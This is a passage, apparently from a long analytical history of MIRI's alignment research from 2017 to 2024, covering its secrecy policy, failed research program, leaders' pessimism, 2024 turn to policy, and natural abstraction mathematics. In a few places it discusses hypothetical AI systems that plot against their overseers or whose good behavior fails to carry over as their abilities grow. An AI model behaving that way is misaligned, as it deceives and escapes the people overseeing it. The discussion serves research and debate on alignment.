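Soares also thought secrecy helped researchers think, because those who expected to publish avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and this ruled out much of what they might have discovered. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported that they could think more freely. Privacy also saved them the time of explaining half-formed ideas, which Soares doubted many outsiders wanted anyway.

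MIRI acknowledged that keeping its research private would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside scientific feedback, speed up other people's work, and raise money. It expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" but thought research would still go faster overall.

The prediction about money soon looked right. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), the campaign raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million, down from $947,000 the year before. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or no longer had the data to compare MIRI with other causes. MIRI could not say how much this had affected donations, because cryptocurrency prices, changes to US tax law and a lack of very large gifts may also have contributed.

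The policy limited what staff could say even to friendly questioners. In November 2019, Shlegeris invited the public to ask him anything in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his technical work as "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math", and warned that he could not answer many questions about it.

### From steady progress to failure

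In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant", in line with its high expectations. It also said the work was going significantly slower than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

The tone had changed a little by December 2019, when MIRI (2019) appealed to donors. Soares again reported "steady progress", but this time said it was slower than he had expected. He said he felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would study a problem for hours and then realize they had been thinking about it wrongly. For example, they would notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and other orderings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

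He wrote that he was disappointed by how much time had gone into "deconfusing myself and shoring up my frameworks", because he had expected exciting results sooner. He still expected results on the core obstacles to alignment "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

Soares reported that he was steadily becoming less confused, which was success by the standard he had set out in 2018. He was disappointed because he also held the work to a more demanding standard, whether the clearer thinking led to anything. This was not simply a change of goal, since MIRI had always wanted enough deconfusion in time to help the people who would build advanced AI. But a reader who measured progress by weekly deconfusion would have had little warning of what came next.

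A year later, MIRI (2020) announced "limited progress" on the research its leaders had been most excited about. Soares wrote that the project had "at this point, largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had "sufficient hope in it for us to continue focusing our main efforts there". In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than it expected.

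Soares applied an unusual test, saying that two people who had both supplied founding ideas for the program no longer had enough hope to make it their main work. He did not say that the theory was wrong or that the researchers had found nothing. Someone else might have applied the same test to the same results and carried on. Some of the staff did carry on, and Soares himself still had some hope for the underlying theory.

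MIRI gave up on the program partly because it believed that alignment researchers had to finish before anyone built AGI. As a hypothetical example, if a program needed 20 years to succeed and AGI were 15 years away, the program would be no use, however good its ideas, and the researchers would do better to try something with a one-in-ten chance of working within 15 years. So a program can make steady progress and still be worth dropping. The argument depends on how fast the work is going, how much remains to be done and how much time is left. Soares gave no figures for any of these, so readers can't check whether it applied to MIRI's program.

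He had no better project to move to. MIRI was "regrouping", and its leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other people. They considered taking in a wider range of approaches, committing to an entirely new one after a period of exploration, or reusing parts of the 2017 work in another form. MIRI presented the choice as a trade-off between looking for a new plan and trying to save the old one, and the decision makes sense only if its leaders thought looking for a new plan was a better use of time.

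Soares could not tell whether the program had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI's execution was at fault, another team could do better with the same ideas, but if the problem is just very hard, that team would need far more time or people. If the theory was flawed, nobody should try it again. Other researchers might have been able to work out which explanation fits best if they had seen the theory and a record of what MIRI tried.

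After the decision, some of the program's staff left MIRI because it was moving away from the kind of work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research or turned to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many people were in each group.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, the top of the range it had forecast a year earlier. Its central estimate had been $6.8 million, and most of the excess came from relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and about $6 million in 2019, so its total spending for the three years comes to roughly $17 million. The private program was MIRI's largest research focus, but MIRI did not publish the program's share of this total. The program cost well under $17 million, since the total also covered other research, recruitment workshops and a new office.

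### The agent foundations work continued

The 2020 statement was about the program begun in 2017, which Soares had given up on, though people sometimes cite it as MIRI's admission that agent foundations had failed. In 2018 MIRI had described the problems in its older agenda as a continuing major focus, which its researchers studied alongside the new directions.

The confusion came up in an online discussion of the update, where one reader thought that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017 and was still pursuing agent foundations and related work. The reader explained that they had used the term broadly, for any research meant to establish what agency is.

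The employee was right about what MIRI had announced, but the reader had a point too. MIRI had written in 2018 that the new program approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that anyone who was not excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The program's failure is therefore some evidence against the wider hope that a small group can work out the foundations of safe AI in time, though not against any particular theorem in agent foundations.

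The older line of work was productive in 2020. Abram Demski highlighted several of his own write-ups, including a revised argument against causal decision theory that he called a "large-ish" result. Kosoy and Alex Appel published a paper on approximation algorithms in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. MIRI named two new frameworks, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public work.

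Scott Garrabrant devised Cartesian frames to avoid deciding beforehand where an agent ends and its environment begins. The usual model takes both as given, along with a fixed channel between them. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of ways the environment might be, and a function from A × E to W, the set of possible worlds. Suppose Ann and Ben can each lift one end of a table, and it rises only if both do. If Ann is the agent and Ben is part of the environment, Ann can ensure that the table stays on the floor but not that it rises. If Ann and Ben together are the agent, they can ensure either outcome. The possible worlds are the same in both cases, and only the boundary between agent and environment differs. Garrabrant used such comparisons to define when one agent is part of another, as Ann is part of the pair, and to study how an agent's choices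 follow one another in time.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel, deals with reasoners who cannot imagine the true state of the world in full. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes its environment, a condition that an agent smaller than its environment can hardly satisfy. In the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy whose expected utility is highest under the worst distribution in the set. For example, every second digit in a stream might repeat the one before it, while the rest follow rules too complicated for the agent to model. The agent can take as its hypothesis the set of all distributions in which the repetition holds. It then bets on the repeated digits and declines to bet on the others. MIRI liked the framework because it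 seemed to apply to many problems, including decision theory and reasoning about oneself, and it became central to Kosoy's later agenda.

Neither framework was a method for building a safe AI system, and MIRI itself judged them its most interesting work. Because Garrabrant had published Cartesian frames, other people could form their own opinions of them, and Rohin Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind, wrote an overview. MIRI cautioned, however, that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

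### How much the admission is worth

Outsiders have good reason to believe Soares when he says he lost hope. Organizations funded by donations rarely announce that their main project has failed, and Soares was writing about ideas that were partly his own. Several people who had worked on the program left MIRI and could have contradicted him. A claim of success would have been much less credible if he had not shown the results.

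MIRI risked less by admitting failure than it might appear. It had already received about $6.4 million in support that year, $4.38 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and it was not holding a winter fundraiser. The failure was also consistent with what MIRI's leaders had long said about the difficulty of alignment. Soares's candor about the outcome is therefore a poor guide to whether he was right about the causes, the deadline or the quality of the ideas, though neither point suggests that he was insincere.

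MIRI's researchers were plainly too optimistic about their own prospects, even though they had far more information than anyone outside. In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, but a little over two years later its leaders had stopped making it their main work. In December 2019 Soares expected exciting results reasonably soon, but a year later he reported that the project had largely failed. "Soon" is too vague to score these expectations as forecasts.

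Later accounts also say the research failed but add little about why. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee giving a personal view described a "research push of 2020/2021" as a speculative project involving many people. The employee thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but said it "resulted in (essentially) nothing". MIRI had already begun to scale back the 2017 program by the end of 2020, so the employee may have meant its last phase or something that grew out of it. The same person called the agent foundations team's work a "slam dunk", which is another reason not to confuse that work with the research push.

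The employee also said that MIRI's staff seem to be fairly well calibrated when they privately estimate a project's chance of success. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the estimates, and MIRI's published forecasts had a mixed record. Another participant had asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, with at least a rough description of any projects too dangerous to explain. The employee answered that MIRI preferred donors willing to back varied experiments without a full justification of each.

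Shlegeris, who had worked on the program, later co-founded Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Speaking with Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he said that by the time Redwood was starting out, MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had been part of. This supports Soares's account, and Shlegeris no longer had a reason to protect MIRI. But he did not say which of the three causes he believed in.

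A later MIRI project suggests that more outside criticism might have helped. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalled that Shlegeris had pointed out serious problems with the research of Kwa's team, mainly that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Kwa said he would have left the project sooner if he had heard these criticisms sooner. MIRI had listed the loss of outside feedback among the downsides of secrecy in 2018. Kwa's account doesn't show whether something similar happened on the 2017 program.

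MIRI does not seem to have published a technical account of the program. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* includes the complaint that, for some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares also found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which concerns how an agent can trust its successors. He wrote in 2018 that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI's review of that year still listed it as forthcoming.

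## Statements that alignment theory is too far behind, 2021 to 2026

Soares gave up on the 2017 program partly because he thought it could not be completed before somebody built AGI. Over the next few years, he and Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to all alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, and concluded that none of it was likely to succeed in time. By January 2024 this was MIRI's official position.

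MIRI's leaders judged the whole field of alignment theory, although they did not run most of the research. They compared its speed with the time they believed was left before AGI. They seldom said what the field should have achieved by a given date, so readers can rarely check their verdict. A team whose program is too slow can switch to a faster one, but if every program is too slow, the main option left is to delay AGI.

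### Slow theory and fast AI

People often confuse the claim that theory advanced slowly with the claim that AI advanced fast. Suppose W units of work remain before anyone can align a very capable AI system, researchers complete v units a year, and someone will build such a system in T years. Researchers will be too late if W/v is greater than T. Nobody can measure W, but the first claim is about v and the second is about T.

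A field that needs 30 more years of work is on schedule if AGI is 40 years away. If new AI systems then lead everyone to expect AGI in 10 years, the field is 20 years behind, even though its research hasn't slowed. A field can also fall behind while the AGI forecast stays the same, because the work goes badly or turns out to be harder than anyone thought. Only this second kind of delay is evidence about the theory itself. MIRI's leaders gave reasons of both kinds, and their emphasis shifted over time towards fast AI progress.

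### "Death with Dignity"

In November 2021 MIRI published a discussion in which someone asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were in charge. He said he didn't know. He thought nearly everyone was avoiding the hard problems, and that their papers told him nothing he couldn't have said beforehand. He made a partial exception for Paul Christiano, who he thought at least had foundational ideas, even if they were wrong. He said something might go right if there were ten more people like Christiano.

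Yudkowsky went further on April 1, 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The date confused many readers. A MIRI employee later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the only jokes were the title and a closing answer in which Yudkowsky pretends the whole post is a joke. MIRI had not adopted such a strategy, but Yudkowsky meant what he wrote about humanity's chances.

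In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish summarized the argument he was replying to, which was that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable strategy or is on track to find one. On that argument, people should try to maximize the log odds of survival by aiming for a dignified death.

If the probability of survival is p, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from a 1-in-1,000 chance to 2 in 1,000 raises the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, and few people would devote a career to that. But in log odds it is a gain of about one bit, the same as going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2. Yudkowsky hoped that counting in log odds would keep people working without having to deceive themselves about their chances. Ladish was willing to grant the premises about doom and log odds, but found the talk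 of dying demotivating.

Yudkowsky did not regret MIRI's own research. He wrote that before MIRI tried, nobody could be sure that a serious effort would not solve alignment, so somebody had to make one. This is a fair reason for having started the work, but it is too easy a standard of progress, because MIRI would have met it whatever its researchers found.

He allowed that he might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes alignment easier, and he wanted people to be ready to take advantage of that. But he warned them not to plan around any particular lucky surprise, and he discounted promising ideas heavily. If a scheme in a new and complicated field like this one seemed to have a 40 percent chance of working, he put its real chance at zero. If it seemed certain to work, even to him, he put it at perhaps 50 percent. Big projects in new fields do often fail for unforeseen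 reasons, but moderately good news will hardly change the estimates of someone who discounts this steeply.

### How MIRI's pessimism changed over time

Yudkowsky recalled that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, so his estimate had fallen a long way. Soares's had fallen much less. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014, before he ran MIRI, that he saw only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to the same MIRI employee, his estimate rose to at least 10 percent after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It later fell when the political situation got worse and when he decided that some key people understood less than he had thought.

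In this account, Soares changed his estimate because of people and politics, not theorems. He was about as pessimistic before MIRI's best years in agent theory as he was afterwards, so his pessimism in 2022 is weak evidence that the research of those years went badly.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with him and Yudkowsky either. The employee had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the five who replied put the chance that AI would go badly wrong at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Five replies may not represent the staff's views.

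### "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which has 43 numbered points. The central one is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Researchers normally learn from failure, but they would not get another attempt if a badly aligned system were capable enough to kill everyone. He also argued that they cannot wait, because he expected about five more developers to have such a system within two years of the first.

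He did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the ideas we lack to a simple improvement in neural networks. For decades, most networks passed signals through an S-shaped function that worked poorly with many layers, until researchers found that a much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, works far better. He thought people would find the equivalent ideas for alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. So his verdict depends on W being large compared with T, and on the lack of second chances.

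He said MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an agent that solves the off-switch problem from its 2014 agenda. This judgement agrees with MIRI's low scores for error tolerance, which makes it more credible than his broader claims.

He was much harsher about the field. He thought most people in AI safety had chosen problems they could appear to succeed at, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He wrote that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress".

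He said he would accept as success a powerful AI system that could carry out a task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This safety standard is low and clear, but nobody can tell whether a project meets it until someone runs the system. The only test he offered for research in progress was that a civilization likely to survive would already have a written plan without obvious holes.

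### Christiano's reply

Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, answered within weeks in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that many alignment projects did not address the key difficulties and that few researchers were working effectively on the problems that mattered most.

Christiano did not think Yudkowsky could know how hard alignment was. Yudkowsky's confidence rested largely on his own experience of working on it, and very few other people had tried. Christiano argued that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure to find a formula for the off-switch problem was little evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky had inferred from slow progress that the problem was hard, but a small and unusual group might make slow progress on a problem of ordinary difficulty.

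Christiano also disagreed that having only one critical try means researchers can learn nothing beforehand. He argued that they can study failures in weaker systems, and that well-aligned systems could help them with alignment research before anyone builds something that could overpower humanity. Whether he was right depends mostly on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually, and results in agent theory do not settle that.

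His objection about MIRI's record is strong, but it weakens the claim that alignment is extraordinarily hard more than the claim that the field is late. A short deadline is still worrying if nobody knows how much work remains and few people are doing the important part.

### Can the pessimists recognize progress?

Yudkowsky said, in effect, that he could recognize progress even if the rest of the field couldn't, because he had found the problems on his list without anyone pointing them out to him. He thought a real peer could have written the list unprompted, and that nobody else had. Christiano thought this was a poor test, because the list was mainly useful for teaching and persuading, and other researchers had reasonably spent their time on other things.

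In 2021, Yudkowsky complained that he could have predicted what alignment papers would say. If he could reliably write down their findings before reading them, this would be good evidence that the field was learning little. He did not publish any such predictions with his complaint, so outsiders had to trust his memory of what he would have said. He admitted that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. He also thought funders could not tell good work from bad without his close supervision, so by his own account, assessing the field depended heavily on his judgment.

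A 2024 exchange produced an answer that does not depend on his judgement. A reader worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research soon seemed to make progress, whether or not the progress was real. Another reader answered that MIRI was right to say what it believed, but that if it turned out to be wrong about how hard progress was, people should trust it less on other subjects and put more trust in the organizations that had been right. A MIRI employee agreed almost word for word. This rule at least makes MIRI accountable for its pessimism, though it would be easier to apply if MIRI had said what real progress would look like.

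### Soares on the hard problem

Soares came closest to saying that alignment theory is too far behind. In July 2022 he went through other researchers' proposals one at a time and asked whether each one dealt with what he called the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI system's abilities start to work in many new areas but its good behavior does not carry over. He had used human evolution to illustrate a similar worry in 2018.

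Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, concluded that the field was "basically not working on" this problem. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares agreed that this would be nice, but asked why truthfulness would survive the turn when other trained habits would not. He thought truthfulness would be harder to instill than a desire for diamonds, because diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms, whereas truthfulness depends on what is in the listener's mind and on how one translates a machine's strange concepts into human ones.

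Another proposal, from Christiano's organization, was to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. He said the scans might show clearly what an animal sees, but become useless once its descendants started thinking about topology. A researcher on the project replied that Soares seemed only to be saying that the problem might have no solution, and found the discussion too vague to be helpful. The researcher's own work was to propose specific algorithms and then look for the best arguments that they would fail.

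Soares made an exception for Wentworth, who has since lost hope that the field will settle on a shared paradigm. Wentworth suspected that useful concepts share a format that depends on the world rather than on any particular mind. Someone who understood this format might be able to find concepts inside an alien mind and choose which ones it should pursue. Soares doubted the hypothesis but said that the research would address the hard problem if it succeeded. He was disappointed that Wentworth was by then working mostly on something else.

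He wrote the post as a series of imaginary conversations and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals. He also said he would be especially brief about colleagues such as Garrabrant and Kosoy, so he gave readers much less help in judging MIRI's own theory than in judging other people's plans. But because he argued publicly, anyone whose proposal he rejected could reply, as the researcher on Christiano's project did.

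Soares also wrote that it would be "an enormous advance" to know how to build an AGI that predictably maximizes the amount of diamond, even after its abilities start to spread. He set no date for this milestone. In 2015 he had used the same example to explain what MIRI could not yet do even with unlimited computing power, so his standard had stayed much the same for seven years, and the work on logical induction and its successors had not met it. He also invited researchers to send him lists of training methods, and said he would change his mind if one surprised him.

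In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that he was pessimistic largely because almost nobody was working on the parts of alignment that seemed most central to him. He complained that people wrongly attributed his pessimism to a belief that alignment was extraordinarily hard in a technical sense. His explanation is close to what Christiano had conceded, and it is more hopeful than a lack of talent or an impossible problem, since new researchers could in principle work on the neglected parts.

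### MIRI's change of strategy in 2024

While its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, were publishing their views in these posts, MIRI had no settled plan and published much less about what it intended to do. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) had ended with a promise of more updates "as our plans solidify". In 2022 a MIRI employee admitted that a strategy post was overdue and hoped for one in the not-too-distant future. It came in January 2024, just over three years after the December 2020 post, which MIRI described there as its previous strategy update. MIRI's regular newsletter also stopped for much of this time, from July 2022 until the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

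In the January update, Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, wrote that MIRI now considered it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made policy its first objective and public communication its second, and said both would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

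MIRI cited both slow progress in theory and fast progress in AI. It wrote that researchers had made little progress relative to what was required, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field worked on questions that missed or assumed away the core difficulties. It also reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that fall, most of its researchers had estimated the time until AGI. The median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

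Another reason for MIRI's decision was that politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. An organization can reasonably move staff out of research for this reason even if the research is going no worse than before.

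In a footnote to the update, Bourgon reported that both Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who followed. This differs from saying that the theory is late, because if they are right, a pause would not help much unless people used it for that. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had written that people would work out the answers in a century if they had unlimited retries. The two views are compatible, since he does not expect people to get those retries, but the later one offers less hope to anyone now working on the theory.

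Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart argued in the same update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to direct more of its research toward safety standards and regulation, and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for both.

Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on theory too soon. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. This reader thought that a field with the wrong concepts can look hopeless shortly before somebody finds the right ones. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light traveled, until Einstein showed that they did not need it.

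This is a good objection to treating slow progress as proof that the problem is intractable, but a weaker one to the argument from a deadline. We remember Einstein because he succeeded, and many fields have stayed confused for generations. A sudden insight would also have to come early enough for someone to turn it into a working method. But if progress comes in jumps, nobody can estimate W/v from the last few years, and MIRI's phrase "very unlikely" suggests more confidence than such a record can support.

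Another reader said they had been telling MIRI since 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and now suspected it was overconfident about how hard alignment was. This reader put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, and thought even that was more than enough to justify something like a pause. By contrast, a MIRI employee replying to a related worry said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not believe alignment would come too late.

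### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

In its January update, MIRI wrote that it was continuing its alignment research programs and expanding its research team. It added in a footnote that its agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 because MIRI had not tried to expand it.

In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the whole team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become more and more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Before deciding to part ways, MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group that raised its own restricted funding and used MIRI only as its legal and financial home.

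MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" in the same announcement and did not cite any failed theorem or abandoned framework. It attributed the closure to how fast AI was advancing, so the closure is very weak evidence about the quality of the theory. When the 2017 program ended, by contrast, Soares thought the underlying ideas might be flawed. MIRI had also chosen not to enlarge the team, so its agent theory progressed slowly partly because it employed so few people to work on it.

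The departing researchers described the decision less gently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on looking for jobs and grants. In August he had been out of work for just over a month and had not found funding, but he was getting back to research.

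MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) explained its change of direction more simply, saying that research at MIRI and in the wider field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It said an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI dated its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn to communications and governance to 2023. Its judgment that research was too slow depended partly on how much time it thought was left, and it had shortened that estimate in the meantime. Readers who saw only this account could easily miss this and conclude that the theorists had failed everyone.

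MIRI said in December 2024 that it still supported some technical alignment work, and a year later it described this as a small amount of in-house research. By then it had about seven full-time communications staff, counting Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. It planned to expand its communications and governance work in 2026.

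The new strategy leaves a role for theory, because MIRI wants any halt to last until people understand AI far better than they do now, which will require more research. In January 2024, MIRI had linked its pessimism about alignment research to the chance that policy would fail to give researchers more time. If governments agreed to a long halt, researchers would have that time, and MIRI's main stated reason for parting with its theorists would no longer apply.

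## Experiments testing Wentworth's theory of abstraction

Wentworth could test his theory of abstraction without waiting for advanced AI, because the theory is supposed to cover existing systems too. He made five attempts between 2021 and 2024. One went fairly well by his own account, and the others did not produce a working method. None was a severe test of the theory.

### Natural abstraction

A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer can predict how it will behave from a few numbers such as its temperature and pressure. John Wentworth explains this by chaos. Nobody can know the molecules' starting positions and speeds exactly, and every collision multiplies the uncertainty. Soon nothing can be predicted except a few quantities that stay fixed, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. An alien or a superintelligence could predict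 no more than we can and would need the same few numbers, because the behavior of gases is what makes concepts like energy useful here.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis extends this idea to everyday concepts such as trees and cars. In April 2021 he split it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
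- People's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind.
- Many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

If all this is true, an AI system will probably have concepts close to ours, which researchers could use to set its goals.

In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth supported the hypothesis with the way babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and learning by brute force which of them show an apple would take about that many labeled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore already have a good idea of what sort of thing is likely to have a name, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions would explain where that idea comes from. But babies all have human brains and AI systems don't, so the example is much better evidence that people's concepts agree with one another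 than that an AI system's would agree with ours.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth published *The Telephone Theorem* in August 2021 and named it after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ what the nth player hears. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures, in bits, how much someone can learn about M₀ from Mₙ. It can't rise from one player to the next, because each player knows only what the last one whispered. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far down the line, each player must therefore pass on almost all the remaining information about the message.

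Wentworth also proved that if Mₙ₊₁ contains exactly the same information about M₀ as Mₙ does, then there are functions f and g such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and f(Mₙ) contains all the information Mₙ has about M₀. For example, if the players garble the words but always keep the length of the message, f and g both return that length.

Physical objects directly affect only what is near them, so the same reasoning applies to a thermometer some distance from a toaster, with the layers of air between them as the players. In a box of gas, the players are the states of the gas at successive moments, and the message that survives is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

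The two quantities need to be equal only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, and keeps repeating this with each new piece. Each cut has an independent random error with variance σ², so no piece exactly matches the one before it. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, and their average length differs from the original length by an error with variance σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ, which is always less than σ². The average therefore still carries information about the first string, however long the cutting goes on.

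The theorem seemed to make computation easier, because Wentworth could now look for quantities that stay equal from layer to layer instead of adding up probabilities over enormous numbers of variables. One reader thought the mathematics was close to a tautology. A more practical difficulty is that the theorem describes a limit, while experiments take place at a finite distance. Wentworth and David Lorell dealt with this two years later.

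### Natural latents

A latent variable is something in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system that people can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
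- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Someone can measure it in either chunk, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version allows an error of up to ε bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Mediation becomes I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, which means that the parts share at most ε bits of information once Λ is known. Redundancy becomes H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, which means that at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ remain once either part is known.

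The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Both variables satisfy mediation. Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Anyone who knows Bob's variable can then translate it into hers.

Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so any information they both contain must also be in his variable. If Alice can determine her variable from either part alone, both parts contain it, and so does Bob's variable. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice's guarantee must hold for those choices too, so her variable must be a function of each part alone, which is redundancy.

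The result is robust to small errors. If Bob's variable misses mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε₂, then someone who knows Bob's has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. At least one outsider has checked this independently, in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which gives another proof of the central step.

In the discussion under *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell acknowledged that the theorem does not cover agents whose predictions agree only approximately, though they have a partial workaround. This gap matters for experiments because two neural networks trained separately will hardly ever agree exactly.

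### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p. Someone flips it 1,000 times to get batch X₁, then another 1,000 times to get batch X₂. If the first batch has 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second. But if we already know p is 0.7, we learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so p satisfies mediation exactly.

The bias p satisfies redundancy only approximately. The share of heads in one batch of 1,000 flips estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is largest for a fair coin, at about 0.016. The two batches therefore give nearly the same estimate. In a December 2023 post also called *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that two single flips, by contrast, have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias.

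The flips determine p only approximately, because no number of them reveals every decimal place. The 2023 definition allows for this, since it requires only that someone who has seen one batch learns little more about Λ from the other. A second batch of equal size shrinks the standard error by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the batches share nearly four bits, so half a bit is small but not negligible. The 2025 definition is stricter, and we would have to round p to satisfy it.

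In their own calculation, Wentworth and Lorell use the crudest possible rounding, recording only whether heads or tails came up more often. The result is almost always the same for both batches. Someone who has seen one batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, anyone who knows p then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result. But the result is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If we know only that heads came up more often, finding 900 heads in the first batch should still make us expect about 900 in the second. Finer rounding explains more of the connection between the batches, but their rounded values differ more often.

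A latent can also be too precise. In the 2023 version for many observations, we can treat each flip as a separate part of the system. If Λ is a slightly blurred estimate of p, 999 flips give as much information about it as all 1,000 do. This isn't true if Λ is the exact number of heads, because that number and 999 of the flips together determine the last one. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this excess precision.

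### The six-month project of 2021

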